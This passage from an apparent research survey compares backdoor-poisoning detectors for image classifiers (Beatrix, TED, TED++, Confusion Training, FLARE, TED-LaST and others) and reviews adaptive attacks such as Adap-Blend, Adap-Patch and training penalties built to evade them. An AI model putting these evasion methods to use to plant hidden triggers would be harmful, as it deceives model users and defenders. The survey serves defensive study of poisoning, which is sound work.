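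They also added a penalty during training that made clean and triggered images respond similarly to corruption. For *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, the strongest penalty reduced TeCo's AUROC from 0.911 to 0.576, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images from 91.5% to 51.1%. For ISSBA, AUROC fell from 0.868 to 0.591 while accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.7% to 89.8%, and the attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time. The same attack did not evade TeCo on GTSRB or CIFAR-100, where AUROC stayed at about 0.91. Training against the detector can therefore produce a backdoor without the property TeCo relies on, but not reliably.

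### Beatrix: comparing correlations between channels

A defender with access to the network's activations can look for triggered inputs by comparing each input's activations with those of clean samples from its predicted class. SCAn compares average activations, which can be nearly the same for triggered and clean samples when the trigger is different for each image. Ma and colleagues therefore designed Beatrix to compare how activations occur together.

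A layer of an image classifier produces several channels, each a grid of activations that records where in the picture a feature occurs. Let v_ik be the activation of channel i at position k. Beatrix multiplies the activations of each pair of channels position by position and adds the products. The results form a Gram matrix:

```
G_ij = Σₖ v_ik v_jk
```

Suppose there are two channels and two positions. In a clean image, both channels have activations of 2 and 0, so their dot product is 2×2 + 0×0 = 4. In a triggered image, the first channel has 2 and 0 and the second has 0 and 2, so the dot product is 0. Each channel's average activation is 1 in both images, but the Gram matrices differ because the two features occur at the same position only in the clean image.

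Beatrix also uses higher orders, in which p is a whole number above 1:

```
G_ij^(p) = ( Σₖ (v_ik)^p (v_jk)^p )^(1/p)
```

Higher orders give more weight to the strongest joint activations. If the products at two positions are 4 and 1, the result is 5 at order 1, 4.12 at order 2 and 4.004 at order 4. Ma and colleagues found that using more than four orders did not improve detection.

A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries at each order, or more than half a million over four orders. A few dozen clean images cannot provide a reliable covariance for that many features. Beatrix instead treats each entry separately and calculates its median and its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median, over clean samples of the predicted class:

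```
allowed range = median ± 10 × MAD
deviation     = 0 inside the range
                (distance outside the range) / (limit crossed) otherwise
score         = average deviation over all entries
```

If an entry has a median of 50 and a MAD of 2, its allowed range is 30 to 70. A value of 84 is 14 above the upper limit, so its deviation is 14/70 = 0.2.

To set the threshold, Beatrix repeatedly holds out some clean images, calculates the ranges from the rest, and scores the held-out images. The defender then picks a percentile of those scores. The 95th percentile, for example, should give a false positive rate of about 5%.

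Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix with 30 clean images per class and 4,000 inputs from each dataset, half of them triggered. With image-specific triggers, Beatrix had an F1 score of 99.8% on GTSRB and 97.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 75.3% and 33.0% for SCAn. SentiNet, which cuts out the most influential region of an image and pastes it onto clean ones, caught no triggered inputs. On fixed triggers, Beatrix did slightly better than SCAn, SentiNet and STRIP, with F1 scores of 98.1% and 97.2%. The check took about 35 microseconds per image, because the defender can compute the statistics of the clean images beforehand and Beatrix needs no modified copies of the input.

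Beatrix's results were weaker on speech and text than on images. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 77.5% of triggered recordings in a speech task. In a text task, it caught 89.8% of inputs whose trigger replaced letters with lookalikes, and 75.2% of those whose trigger was a generated sentence.

Beatrix works only if clean and triggered inputs produce different activations at the layer it examines, but the activations don't have to form clusters or have different means. In the earlier example of two groups spread along crossing lines, the Gram matrices would differ even though the means are the same.

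An attacker who controls the training can produce a backdoor that lacks the difference detection requires. Ma and colleagues added a penalty on the distance between the Gram matrices of triggered images and those of clean images in the target class. They note that evading Beatrix greatly reduced the model's performance, which is true of the stronger penalties. With a moderate penalty on CIFAR-10, however, Beatrix caught only 51.7% of triggered inputs at a false positive rate of 1%. The network still classified 89.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 93.9% without the penalty, and the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time. On GTSRB, Beatrix still caught 93.6% of triggered inputs under the same penalty.

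### TED: following the input through the layers

Beatrix depends on finding a difference at a chosen layer. *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics* introduced SSDT, a backdoor that makes this difference harder to find. SSDT is source-specific, and its trigger changes from image to image. The same paper proposed TED, a detector that follows how an input's position changes from layer to layer.

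*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends a method called TED. At each layer, TED sorts the clean reference samples by their distance from the input and records the rank of the first one whose true class matches the input's predicted class. If the prediction is "bird" and the nearest samples are, in order, a plane, a ship and a bird, the rank is 3.

A real bird should lie fairly close to other birds throughout the network. A triggered plane starts near planes and has to end up near birds, so its ranks should follow an unusual path. TED describes the normal paths with principal component analysis and measures how poorly they fit the input:

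```
R(x)  = (R₁, R₂, …, R_L)         (ranks at layers 1 to L)
R̂(x)  = U Uᵀ R(x)                (closest fit to the clean pattern)
score = ‖R(x) − R̂(x)‖²
```

The columns of U are the main directions of variation in the clean samples' ranks. Suppose there are three layers, and clean ranks usually follow the proportions 2:1:1. An input with ranks of 5, 2 and 2 has a closest fit of 4.67, 2.33 and 2.33, and a score of 0.33. A triggered input with ranks of 4, 30 and 1 has a closest fit of 13, 6.5 and 6.5, and a score of 663.5. TED flags it because of its rank of 30 in the middle layer, even though its rank in the last layer is as low as possible.

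TED depends on a form of latent separation, because it requires a triggered input to have unusual neighbours at some layer. Clean and triggered inputs don't have to separate in the last layer or form clusters in any layer.

Ranks record only the order of the neighbours, not their distance. An input could lie far from every clean sample and still have one from its predicted class as its nearest neighbour, and TED would then give it the best possible rank. Le and colleagues show this with the Trojan attack, whose trigger strongly activates chosen neurons. With five clean images per class on CIFAR-10, TED's AUROC for this attack was only 0.629. *TED-LaST (2025)* modifies TED to resist attacks that deliberately distort the neighbour relations.

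### TED++ and a comparison of the detectors

Le and colleagues' detector, TED++, follows the same procedure as TED but adds a distance check at each layer. It uses the distances between nearby clean samples to estimate how widely a class normally spreads. If the input is further than this from the nearest clean sample of its predicted class, TED++ replaces its rank with the worst possible one. For example, with 50 reference images, an input classified as a bird gets a rank of 50 instead of 1 if its nearest neighbour is a bird that is too far away.

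The table compares TED and TED++ with STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC, which amplifies activations inside the network and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It shows AUROC on CIFAR-10 for five of the nine attacks, and the average over all nine on each dataset. TED and TED++ used five clean images per class.

| Attack | STRIP | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 0.641 | 0.964 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
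| Warped image (WaNet) | 0.456 | 0.725 | 0.974 | 0.965 | 0.917 |
| Image-specific trigger | 0.987 | 0.966 | 1.000 | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Source-specific | 0.460 | 0.600 | 0.834 | 0.686 | 1.000 |
| SSDT | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.485 | 0.925 | 0.998 |
| All nine, CIFAR-10 | 0.691 | 0.768 | 0.888 | 0.830 | 0.967 |
| All nine, GTSRB | 0.771 | 0.604 | 0.837 | 0.907 | 0.958 |

The three methods that monitor outputs performed close to chance on SSDT, and also on the source-specific attack when Le and colleagues repeated the test on GTSRB. This fits the explanation that these methods need a trigger that works largely by itself. TED and TED++ don't need that, because a triggered image of a plane can still have unusual neighbours in the layers before the network classifies it as a bird.

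STRIP's results vary widely between studies. For *BadNets* on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.989 in Guo and colleagues' tests, 0.790 in one of Liu and colleagues', and 0.641 in Le and colleagues'. The disagreement is larger for image-specific triggers. On CIFAR-10, Liu and colleagues measured 0.283, meaning triggered inputs usually had higher entropy than clean ones, while Le and colleagues measured 0.987. Liu and colleagues found that STRIP's performance depends on the type of network, but these two tests used similar networks. Differences in implementation or attack settings may explain the rest of the disagreement.

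The scores for TED and TED++ may also be imprecise. Their CIFAR-10 scores are all multiples of 0.0004, or 1/2,500, which suggests that each test used about 50 clean and 50 triggered inputs. A difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods would then mean little, but the gap between 0.925 and 0.485 on SSDT is too large to be due to chance.

TED++ needs less clean data than TED. When Le and colleagues reduced the reference set to two images per class, TED's average AUROC fell to 0.692 on CIFAR-10 and 0.650 on GTSRB, while TED++ still reached 0.946 and 0.878. If the reference set has no images of the predicted class, TED++ uses the most probable class that the set does contain. With 40% of the classes missing, its average AUROC was 0.880 on CIFAR-10 and 0.869 on GTSRB.

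On Tiny ImageNet, IBD-PSC did better than TED++ on three of the four attacks, scoring between 0.951 and 1.000, compared with 0.882 to 0.960 for TED++. On SSDT, however, IBD-PSC scored 0.335 and TED++ scored 0.792.

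## Can an attacker remove the separation?

Chen and colleagues, who published Activation Clustering in 2018, saw no obvious way for an attacker who can tamper with the data but not the training to evade it. The attacker would need poisoned samples whose activations resemble those of the target class, without knowing which network the defender will train or with what settings. Tailoring the images to one network might produce a backdoor that doesn't work on new inputs. The attacker could instead adjust every input at inference time, but would then lose the convenience of a trigger as simple as a Post-it note. They said the question needed further work.

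### Poisoned images with no visible trigger

The first evidence against the separation assumption came from *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020; first released in 2019). Its poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class, have the correct label and contain no visible trigger, but the network's internal representations of them resemble those of triggered images from another class.

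One experiment used ten pairs of ImageNet classes, with 100 poisoned images added to 800 clean ones in each target class. Given the poisoned class, Spectral Signatures removed 135 images per pair. These included no poisoned images in eight of the pairs, and 55 and 8 in the other two. Removing 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones each time, so in most pairs the poisoned images were less extreme than the clean ones along the direction the method uses to score images.

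This test was easier for the attacker than the case Chen and colleagues considered. The victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network. The feature extractor stayed fixed and the attacker had a copy of it, so the poisoned images had exactly the latent representations the attacker had designed. Retraining also could not amplify the trigger's signal in those representations.

The attack largely fails without this advantage. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) tested it on three types of network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, and it succeeded 4.1% of the time on average. The paper also introduced an attack with no visible trigger in the training data, which succeeded 85.3% of the time on one of these networks. Both detectors weakened this second attack. Spectral Signatures reduced its success rate to 37.2%, and Activation Clustering reduced it to 15.2% but also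 lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.2% to 72.4%.

### When the attacker controls training

A backdoor can work without any separation. If a network represented an image of a plane with the trigger identically to an image of a bird, it would classify both as birds. Ordinary training rewards the network only for correct labels, but an attacker who runs the training can also reward it for representing poisoned and clean samples similarly.

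Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested such an attacker on two datasets and two types of network. They poisoned 5% of the training set, then compared ordinary training with training that also hid the backdoor. The table shows how much of the poison remained after filtering with Spectral Signatures, and how often the attack succeeded after retraining on the filtered data.

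| Dataset and network | Poison left, ordinary training | Poison left, hidden backdoor | Attack success afterwards, ordinary | Attack success afterwards, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 1.7% | 63.0% | 1.1% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2.4% | 46.9% | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| GTSRB, DenseNet | 1.5% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| GTSRB, VGG | 0.6% | 54.4% | 0.3% | 90.3% |

Removing the same number of images at random would have left about 54% of the poison on CIFAR-10 and 31% on GTSRB. Spectral Signatures therefore did no better than chance on CIFAR-10 and worse than chance on GTSRB.

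Activation Clustering also did badly. Tan and Shokri scored its clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect split between poisoned and clean samples and about 0 for a random one. The index was at least 0.979 after ordinary training, but ranged from 0.0006 to 0.642 when the attacker hid the backdoor. Even when the defender removed the cluster with more poison in it, the attack succeeded at least 74.3% of the time after retraining.

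These results depend on the defender inspecting the attacker's network. The poisoned images themselves were ordinary, and both detectors worked almost perfectly on a network trained on them in the usual way. A defender with the data could train such a network and find the poison. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) similarly argues that, for an attack of this kind, concealment that comes from the attacker's training objective is hard to transfer to a model trained without it.

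Tan and Shokri showed that a backdoor can exist without separation between poisoned and clean samples, but not that an attacker who controls only the training data could prevent that separation. Such an attacker has to rely on the defender's training to make the samples overlap in latent space.

### A trigger that doesn't predict the label by itself

Qi and colleagues tested whether a data-only attacker could remove the separation. They started from two of the explanations for it, that the trigger produces a dominant signal and that the network learns a shortcut. Both assume that the trigger predicts the target label by itself. They therefore designed poisoned datasets in which the trigger is not enough to predict the label, so the network has to combine it with ordinary features of the image.

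As with a source-specific backdoor, the network then relies less on the trigger, which brings the poisoned samples closer to the clean ones in latent space. Spectral methods detect the variance added by the gap between the two groups' means, and halving that gap cuts this variance to a quarter.

A source-specific backdoor, however, still follows a simple rule, such as "a grey pixel on a plane means bird". In tests by Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE removed all the poisoned samples from such an attack. They argue that no comparably simple rule fits the data in their own attacks.

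### Results on CIFAR-10

Qi and colleagues compared two adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, with six earlier ones. Each attack added 150 samples with the target label, and the results are averages over three runs. Because data augmentation (randomly flipping and cropping the training images) can affect detection, they tested each detector with and without it and reported the better result. The table gives the silhouette score for the target class and the share of poisoned samples that each detector removed.

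| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 0.47 | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Image-specific trigger (Dynamic) | 0.44 | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Clean-label | 0.40 | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
| Image-specific trigger (ISSBA) | 0.39 | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Source-specific | 0.29 | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
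| Blended image | 0.26 | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Adap-Blend | 0.11 | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adap-Patch | 0.09 | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The change in SPECTRE's results is the clearest evidence. SPECTRE removed at least 96.4% of the poison from every earlier attack, and after retraining those attacks succeeded at most 7.7% of the time. But after SPECTRE, Adap-Blend still succeeded 69.0% of the time and Adap-Patch 94.8%. Both attacks succeeded at least 62% of the time after each of the four defences.

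SPECTRE may have failed partly because it searched the wrong class. It removed none of the Adap-Patch poison in any of the three runs, while a random choice of 225 images from the target class would include about 4% of the poison.

The adaptive attacks made less difference to Activation Clustering and SCAn than the zeros suggest. Neither detector removed any poisoned samples from the ordinary blended attack, so Adap-Blend could not make their results worse. The averages near 33% and 67% also suggest that they often found almost all the poisoned samples in one or two of the three runs and few or none in the others. Much of the problem seems to have been that there were so few poisoned samples. When Qi and colleagues doubled the number in the blended attack to 300, Activation Clustering removed 85.3% of them and SCAn removed 94.7%.

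In other experiments, Qi and colleagues tested the proposed mechanism more directly by comparing attacks that used the same triggers but differed in whether the trigger alone predicted the target label. They did this for both adaptive attacks and for an m-way attack, which divides the poison among several triggers.

| Triggers | Removed by SPECTRE, trigger sufficient | Removed by SPECTRE, trigger not sufficient | Attack success without a defence, sufficient | Attack success without a defence, not sufficient |
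|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in Adap-Blend | 67.3% | 6.9% | 89.0% | 76.5% |
| As in Adap-Patch | 94.7% | 0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| m-way | 64.0% | 10.0% | 87.7% | 73.8% |

The change in what the trigger predicts accounts for most of the drop in all three cases, but it wasn't sufficient by itself. A version of Adap-Blend with this change but none of the attack's other features succeeded only 52.1% of the time, and SPECTRE removed 28.0% of its poison.

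### The cost to the attacker

Data that weaken the link between the trigger and the target label also make the backdoor harder to learn. Adap-Blend succeeded 76.5% of the time before any defence, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary blended attack. As Qi and colleagues weakened the link further, SPECTRE's elimination rate fell to zero, but the attack's success rate also fell, eventually to 56.5%. The loss was much smaller for Adap-Patch, which succeeded 97.5% of the time on this network.

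The attacks also depend on the number of poisoned samples, and work best at moderate poisoning rates. With 50 poisoned samples, Adap-Blend succeeded only 18.1% of the time. With 1,000, the most tested, the detectors found many more of the poisoned samples. Qi and colleagues suggest that a pattern this common in the target class is so useful for classification that the network learns a strong signal for the trigger anyway. A defender can't assume that an attacker will stay within the moderate range or know where it lies for a new dataset.

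### The difference that remains

Qi and colleagues also used the true labels for poisoned and clean samples, which no defender has, to fit the linear boundary that best separated the two groups. The adaptive attacks brought the groups much closer together than ordinary attacks did, but the distributions on either side of the boundary still differed.

Part of that difference could come from fitting the boundary to the same samples it then divides. With 64 activations in this network's latent representation, even 150 clean samples picked at random would appear shifted by about two-thirds of a standard deviation along the direction that best distinguished them from the rest. The silhouette scores don't have this problem because they involve no fitted boundary. A random split would score about 0, and the adaptive attacks scored 0.11 and 0.09, so some real separation probably remained.

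The adaptive attacks show that detectors can't always find poisoned samples without labels that mark them, but poisoned and clean samples may still differ in latent space. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the training data could make the two groups indistinguishable.

### Other datasets and networks

The attacks also evaded SPECTRE on larger images, from a ten-class subset of ImageNet called Imagenette. SPECTRE removed all the poisoned samples from two ordinary attacks but none from the two adaptive ones. Without a defence, the adaptive attacks succeeded 60.8% and 85.7% of the time.

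The results on GTSRB are less informative. SPECTRE removed no poison from either adaptive attack, but it also removed none from three of the four ordinary attacks that Qi and colleagues tried. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability*, an earlier version of their paper, reports the same results. Spectral Signatures removed 43.0% of the poison from Adap-Blend and 74.4% from Adap-Patch, but it also discarded 17.9% and 25.4% of the clean images.

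The results also depended on the network architecture. On VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures, a detector from 2018, removed 59.3% of the Adap-Blend poison and 53.3% of the Adap-Patch poison, while the other three detectors, including newer ones, removed none. On MobileNet-V2, Spectral Signatures removed about 3% of each. So in at least one network, a good deal of separation remained along the direction of greatest variance.

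*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) independently tested both attacks on four datasets with a larger residual network and found that the attacks themselves were unreliable. The table shows attack success without a defence, with *BadNets* for comparison.

| Attack and share of data poisoned | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
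| *BadNets*, 0.3% | 100% | 99.8% | 94.0% | 86.7% |
| Adap-Blend, 0.3% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 81.6% | 54.4% |
| Adap-Blend, 5% | 53.9% | 90.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% |
| Adap-Patch, 0.3% | 92.2% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Adap-Patch, 5% | 30.1% | 66.7% | 41.6% | 20.2% |

With 0.3% of the data poisoned, Adap-Patch worked on CIFAR-10 but almost never on the other datasets. Qi and colleagues had reached an 85.7% attack success rate on Imagenette, but they strengthened the attack for that dataset, so an attacker may need to tune it for each dataset. An attacker who controls only the data would have to do that without seeing the defender's network.

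On CIFAR-10, Tajalli and colleagues confirmed that the adaptive attacks reduce separation. With 0.3% poisoning, the silhouette score was 0.05 for Adap-Patch and 0.15 for Adap-Blend, compared with 0.36 for *BadNets* and 0.28 for the ordinary blended attack. They calculated these scores on a two-dimensional map of the representations, so the values aren't comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. The reduction was smaller on Tiny ImageNet, where Adap-Blend scored 0.31 and the ordinary blended attack scored 0.42.

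A low score may mean that the attack failed, rather than that the backdoor is well hidden. Adap-Patch had one of the lowest scores on Imagenette, −0.05, but it succeeded only 0.6% of the time there. A network that never learns the trigger is unlikely to represent poisoned samples differently from clean ones.

### Hidden in training, visible in use

Hiding poisoned samples in a training set doesn't necessarily hide triggered inputs at test time. Tajalli and colleagues measured the distance between the representations of triggered and clean test inputs along directions chosen to tell them apart. At 0.3% poisoning on CIFAR-10, the distance was 2.10 for the adaptive attack Adap-Blend and 2.08 for the ordinary blended attack, so by this measure the adaptive attack did not reduce the separation.

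Detectors that work on single inputs gave mixed results. In tests by Qi and colleagues, at a false positive rate of about 10%, STRIP caught 99.9% of triggered inputs for Adap-Patch but only 7.4% for Adap-Blend. It caught only 14.3% for the ordinary blended attack, so the adaptation did not cause most of that weakness. An attacker could make Adap-Patch harder for STRIP to catch by changing the trigger at inference time, but this made the attack succeed less often. In one version, STRIP caught 35.0% of triggered inputs and the attack worked 59.7% of the time. *TED-LaST* reports that both adaptive attacks also evade TED, which looks for unusual neighbours at many layers instead of one. Developers of newer detectors test against these attacks, as in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), which uses Adap-Blend.

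## What do newer detectors use when the final layer no longer separates the samples?

A defender who has the training data can choose which network to inspect, and poisoned and clean samples sometimes separate again in a different network. Qi and colleagues tested their adaptive attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, mainly on a small network with about 270,000 parameters, where SPECTRE removed little or none of the poison. *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* tested both attacks on a standard ResNet-18, with 11.2 million parameters. On CIFAR-10, SPECTRE removed 90.2% of the Adap-Blend poison and 77.8% of the Adap-Patch poison, and both attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time after retraining. On GTSRB, with the same network, SPECTRE removed none of the poison from either attack.

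A larger network can therefore help, but not reliably. Newer detectors use evidence other than clusters in the final layer, and each depends on its own assumption.

### Confusion Training

Most detectors train a network in the usual way and rely on the poisoned samples to stand out in it. In Confusion Training, introduced in the same paper, the defender instead trains a network that fails at the real task but still learns the backdoor. The defender can do this because the attacker loses all influence once the defender has the data.

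The network first trains on the suspect data as usual. Each further training step then uses two batches of images. One comes from the suspect data, with the labels it arrived with. The other comes from a clean reference set, and the defender gives each of its images a random wrong label. The network minimises

```
loss = [ L(suspect batch, given labels) + (λ − 1) · L(clean batch, wrong labels) ] / λ
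```

where L is the ordinary classification loss and λ is greater than 2, so the wrong labels count for more than the given ones.

Suppose there are ten classes and λ is 20. The suspect data label pictures of birds as birds, while the clean batch, which has 19 times the weight, labels them as other classes. A network that can use only ordinary features does best by giving a picture of a bird a 5% probability of being a bird and about 10.6% for each other class. But if a picture of a plane has a grey pixel and the label "bird", the network can keep the rule that the pixel means "bird", because no image in the clean batch has the pixel. At the end, the defender flags every training sample whose label the network still predicts.

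The defender draws new wrong labels at every step, since the network could otherwise memorise them. The reference images don't need correct labels beforehand, because the network from the first stage classifies clean images well enough to supply them. In practice the defender runs several rounds and drops the samples with the highest loss after each, which raises the share of poisoned samples among those that remain. A mixture model similar to SCAn's then identifies the likely target classes, so the method still uses some clustering.

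Instead of latent separability, Confusion Training assumes that a network can still fit the poisoned samples after ordinary features become useless. It also assumes that the reference set resembles the clean training data.

In its developers' tests against eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on GTSRB, including both adaptive attacks, the method removed at least 94.2% of the poisoned samples and at most 3.5% of the clean ones. After retraining, no attack succeeded more than 5% of the time. On the full ImageNet training set of 1.3 million images, with 1% poisoned, the method removed at least 99.5% of the poisoned images in three attacks and only 0.1% of the clean ones. On Ember, a dataset of 600,000 malicious and harmless programs, it cut the success rates of two attacks from 84.0% and 62.1% to zero.

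The method gave stable results with ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, apparently because those two are harder to train under such contradictory instructions. The main experiments used 2,000 clean images. With 250, the method discarded up to 21.4% of the clean CIFAR-10 data and detected only 84.3% of the Adap-Patch poison samples, though accuracy after retraining stayed above 91%.

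### An outside test of Confusion Training

An attacker who knows about Confusion Training would want the backdoor to depend on ordinary features, so that the confusion destroys both. An all-to-all attack does this. Its trigger moves each class to the next one, so the network has to recognise a plane before it can call the triggered plane a car. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned this way, Confusion Training removed 86.6% of the poisoned samples, and the attack succeeded 5.7% of the time after retraining. It removed 83.6% in another test, where the trigger only rotated the image and added no pattern. Both were existing attacks that the developers expected to be difficult for their method, but neither was optimised against it.

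*FLARE*, which presents a rival detector, tested Confusion Training with 10% of the data poisoned. The table compares the share of poison removed from CIFAR-10 in the two sets of tests. In an untargeted attack, triggered images get random labels, because the attacker only wants the model to be wrong.

| Attack | Tested by its developers | Tested by FLARE's developers |
|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 100% | 100% |
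| Blended image | 100% | 100% |
| Warped image (WaNet) | 96.5% | 98.4% |
| Clean-label | 100% | 0% |
| All-to-all | 86.6% | 4.1% |
| Untargeted | Not tested | 0.1% |

The clean-label result is probably weak evidence about the method, because the target class apparently had no clean images left for the poisoned ones to differ from. Ten per cent of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, an entire class, and a clean-label attack takes all its images from the target class. The networks reached only about 84% accuracy, roughly what we would expect from a network that classifies nine classes normally and misses the tenth.

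The all-to-all result is more damaging. The attack's dependence on ordinary features explains why it should be hard to detect, but both tests shared that dependence, so something else must explain the gap between 86.6% and 4.1%. The poisoning rates differed by a factor of ten, and FLARE's developers used the published code with its default settings. A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate and would probably start with the default settings too.

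### Combining all the layers

All-to-all attacks also show why a detector that uses only one layer can fail. When *FLARE* plotted such an attack with the *BadNets* trigger, the poisoned samples were separate from the clean ones in early and middle layers, such as the sixth and tenth, but mixed with them in deeper layers. With a warping trigger, most layers showed no visible separation. FLARE therefore collects evidence from every layer.

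For each sample, FLARE takes one number from each channel. It defines a bell curve using the mean and variance that the network stored for that channel during training, finds the curve's height at every activation in the channel's grid, and keeps the lowest height. For example, if a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and its grid contains the activations 0.2, −0.5 and 3, the heights are 0.391, 0.352 and 0.004, so FLARE keeps 0.004. An activation far above or below the channel's mean gives a low number.

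FLARE compresses these numbers into fewer dimensions. It then clusters the whole training set at once, because an all-to-all attack spreads its poison over every class. The last few layers separate the clean classes, which would split the clean data into many clusters, so FLARE removes these layers one at a time until the larger of the two main clusters is stable. It may therefore discard the layer that most earlier detectors rely on.

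FLARE then treats the more stable of the two clusters as poisoned. A cluster's stability is the range of densities over which it stays in one piece, where density is 1 divided by the distance between neighbouring samples. A cluster that forms when neighbours are 2 units apart and breaks up when they are 0.5 apart lasts from density 0.5 to density 2, so its stability is 1.5. One that forms at 4 units and breaks up at 2 lasts from density 0.25 to 0.5, so its stability is 0.25. FLARE needs no clean reference set, but it assumes that the trigger causes extreme activations somewhere in the network and that samples sharing a trigger resemble each other more closely than clean images do.

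In tests of 22 attacks on CIFAR-10, FLARE removed at least 95.8% of the poisoned samples in all but one, and it never removed more than 0.3% of the clean samples. The exception was an untargeted attack with a warping trigger, where it removed 80.5% of the poisoned samples. The threshold for deciding that the larger cluster holds together worked well at values from 0.01 to 0.03, but at 0.04 FLARE discarded 33.9% of the clean data in one test.

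These results come from FLARE's developers, and their adaptive test was mild. They used Adap-Patch to poison 10% of the data, or 5,000 images, and FLARE removed 92.1% of the poisoned images. Adap-Patch is harder to detect when it uses far fewer samples. Qi and colleagues used 150, fewer than half of the roughly 400 that FLARE missed. For other attacks, the lowest poisoning rate FLARE's developers tested was 2%, or 1,000 images, so its performance against a few hundred well-hidden samples is an open question.

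### TED-LaST: comparing an input with its own class

TED also uses many layers, but it screens inputs to a model that has already been trained. It learns one pattern of normal ranks from the clean samples of all classes together. *TED-LaST* argues that this pattern is too broad, since a triggered input can escape detection by following a path that would be normal for another class.

TED-LaST learns a separate pattern for each class and compares an input only with the pattern for its predicted class. The reasoning is that an image of a plane with the trigger has to move further between layers to end up among the birds than an image of a real bird does. We can measure this distance by adding up the changes in rank from layer to layer. In the earlier example, the clean input had ranks of 5, 2 and 2, a total change of 3. The triggered input had ranks of 4, 30 and 1, a total change of 26 + 29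 = 55. Adaptive attacks produce some triggered inputs with much smaller totals, so TED-LaST also gives more weight to the layers that best separate a class from the others.

To find those layers, it links each clean sample to its nearest neighbours and calculates the modularity of the links:

```
Q = Σᵢ [ Eᵢ/m − (kᵢ/2m)² ]
```

The sum runs over two groups, the samples predicted to be in the class and all the others. Here m is the total number of links, Eᵢ is the number inside group i, and kᵢ is the number of link ends in that group. Suppose there are ten links, with four among samples predicted to be birds, five among the other samples and one between the groups. Then Q = 0.4 − 0.45² + 0.5 − 0.55² = 0.395. Links placed at random would give a value near 0.

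TED-LaST rescales these values so that the best layer for each class has a weight of 1 and the worst has a weight of 0, then multiplies the ranks by the weights. It therefore ignores the worst layer for each class, and an input whose path was unusual only at that layer would pass as clean. The new assumption is that a triggered input deviates from its predicted class at layers where that class is distinct.

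The table shows F1 scores for the two adaptive attacks.

| Dataset and attack | TED | TED-LaST |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 69.4% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 79.3% | 92.9% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Blend | 95.4% | 96.7% |
| GTSRB, Adap-Patch | 60.1% | 98.0% |

The TED-LaST paper also tests harder attacks that combine three tricks: correctly labelled images with the trigger, a partial trigger during training, and one trigger with several target classes. TED-LaST kept its precision above 90% and F1 score above 85% in every test. In the worst case, these scores imply it caught about 80% of triggered inputs.

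In the tests of Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, half the inputs carried a trigger and the threshold flagged about 5% of the clean ones, so precision would be much lower where triggered inputs are rare. TED-LaST also used 200 clean images per class, compared with five for TED++.

The same team developed TED and the detector compared with it, so the comparison is not an attempt to make a competitor look bad. Two members of the team also worked on FLARE. The combined attacks targeted separability in general, and none tried to imitate the target class's rank pattern at the layers with the highest weights. Several were also easy to notice because the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks classified only 78 to 86% of clean images correctly.

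### Measuring influence

A poisoned sample could lie among clean ones and still have a different effect on training. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense*, base their detector on influence functions, a standard tool for estimating such effects without retraining the network. If the training set gave slightly more weight to a sample z, the loss on another sample z′ would change in proportion to

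```
−∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)
```

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. A negative value means that training on z helps the network to fit z′. Two planes with a grey pixel labelled "bird" should help each other in this way, while a picture of a real bird should do little for either. The assumption is then that poisoned and clean samples affect training differently, wherever they lie in latent space.

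The two kinds of evidence are not independent, though, because a sample's gradient in the final layer is its prediction error multiplied by its latent representation. If an attacker could give a poisoned sample exactly the same representation as a clean one with the same label, both would have the same gradient in that layer and the same influence through it, so any remaining difference would have to come from earlier layers. Scoring samples by the effect of removing each one alone has another weakness. With 150 poisoned samples, the network would still learn the trigger from the other 149. *Stronger Separability, Stronger Defense* belongs to a line of work on screening data before the final training run, so its natural test would be an attack like Adap-Patch at a low poisoning rate.

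### BARBIE: which representation wins?

A buyer who receives only a finished model has no suspect samples to cluster. For this case, *BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) redefines separability in terms of which of two latent representations controls the output when they are mixed, rather than how far apart they are.

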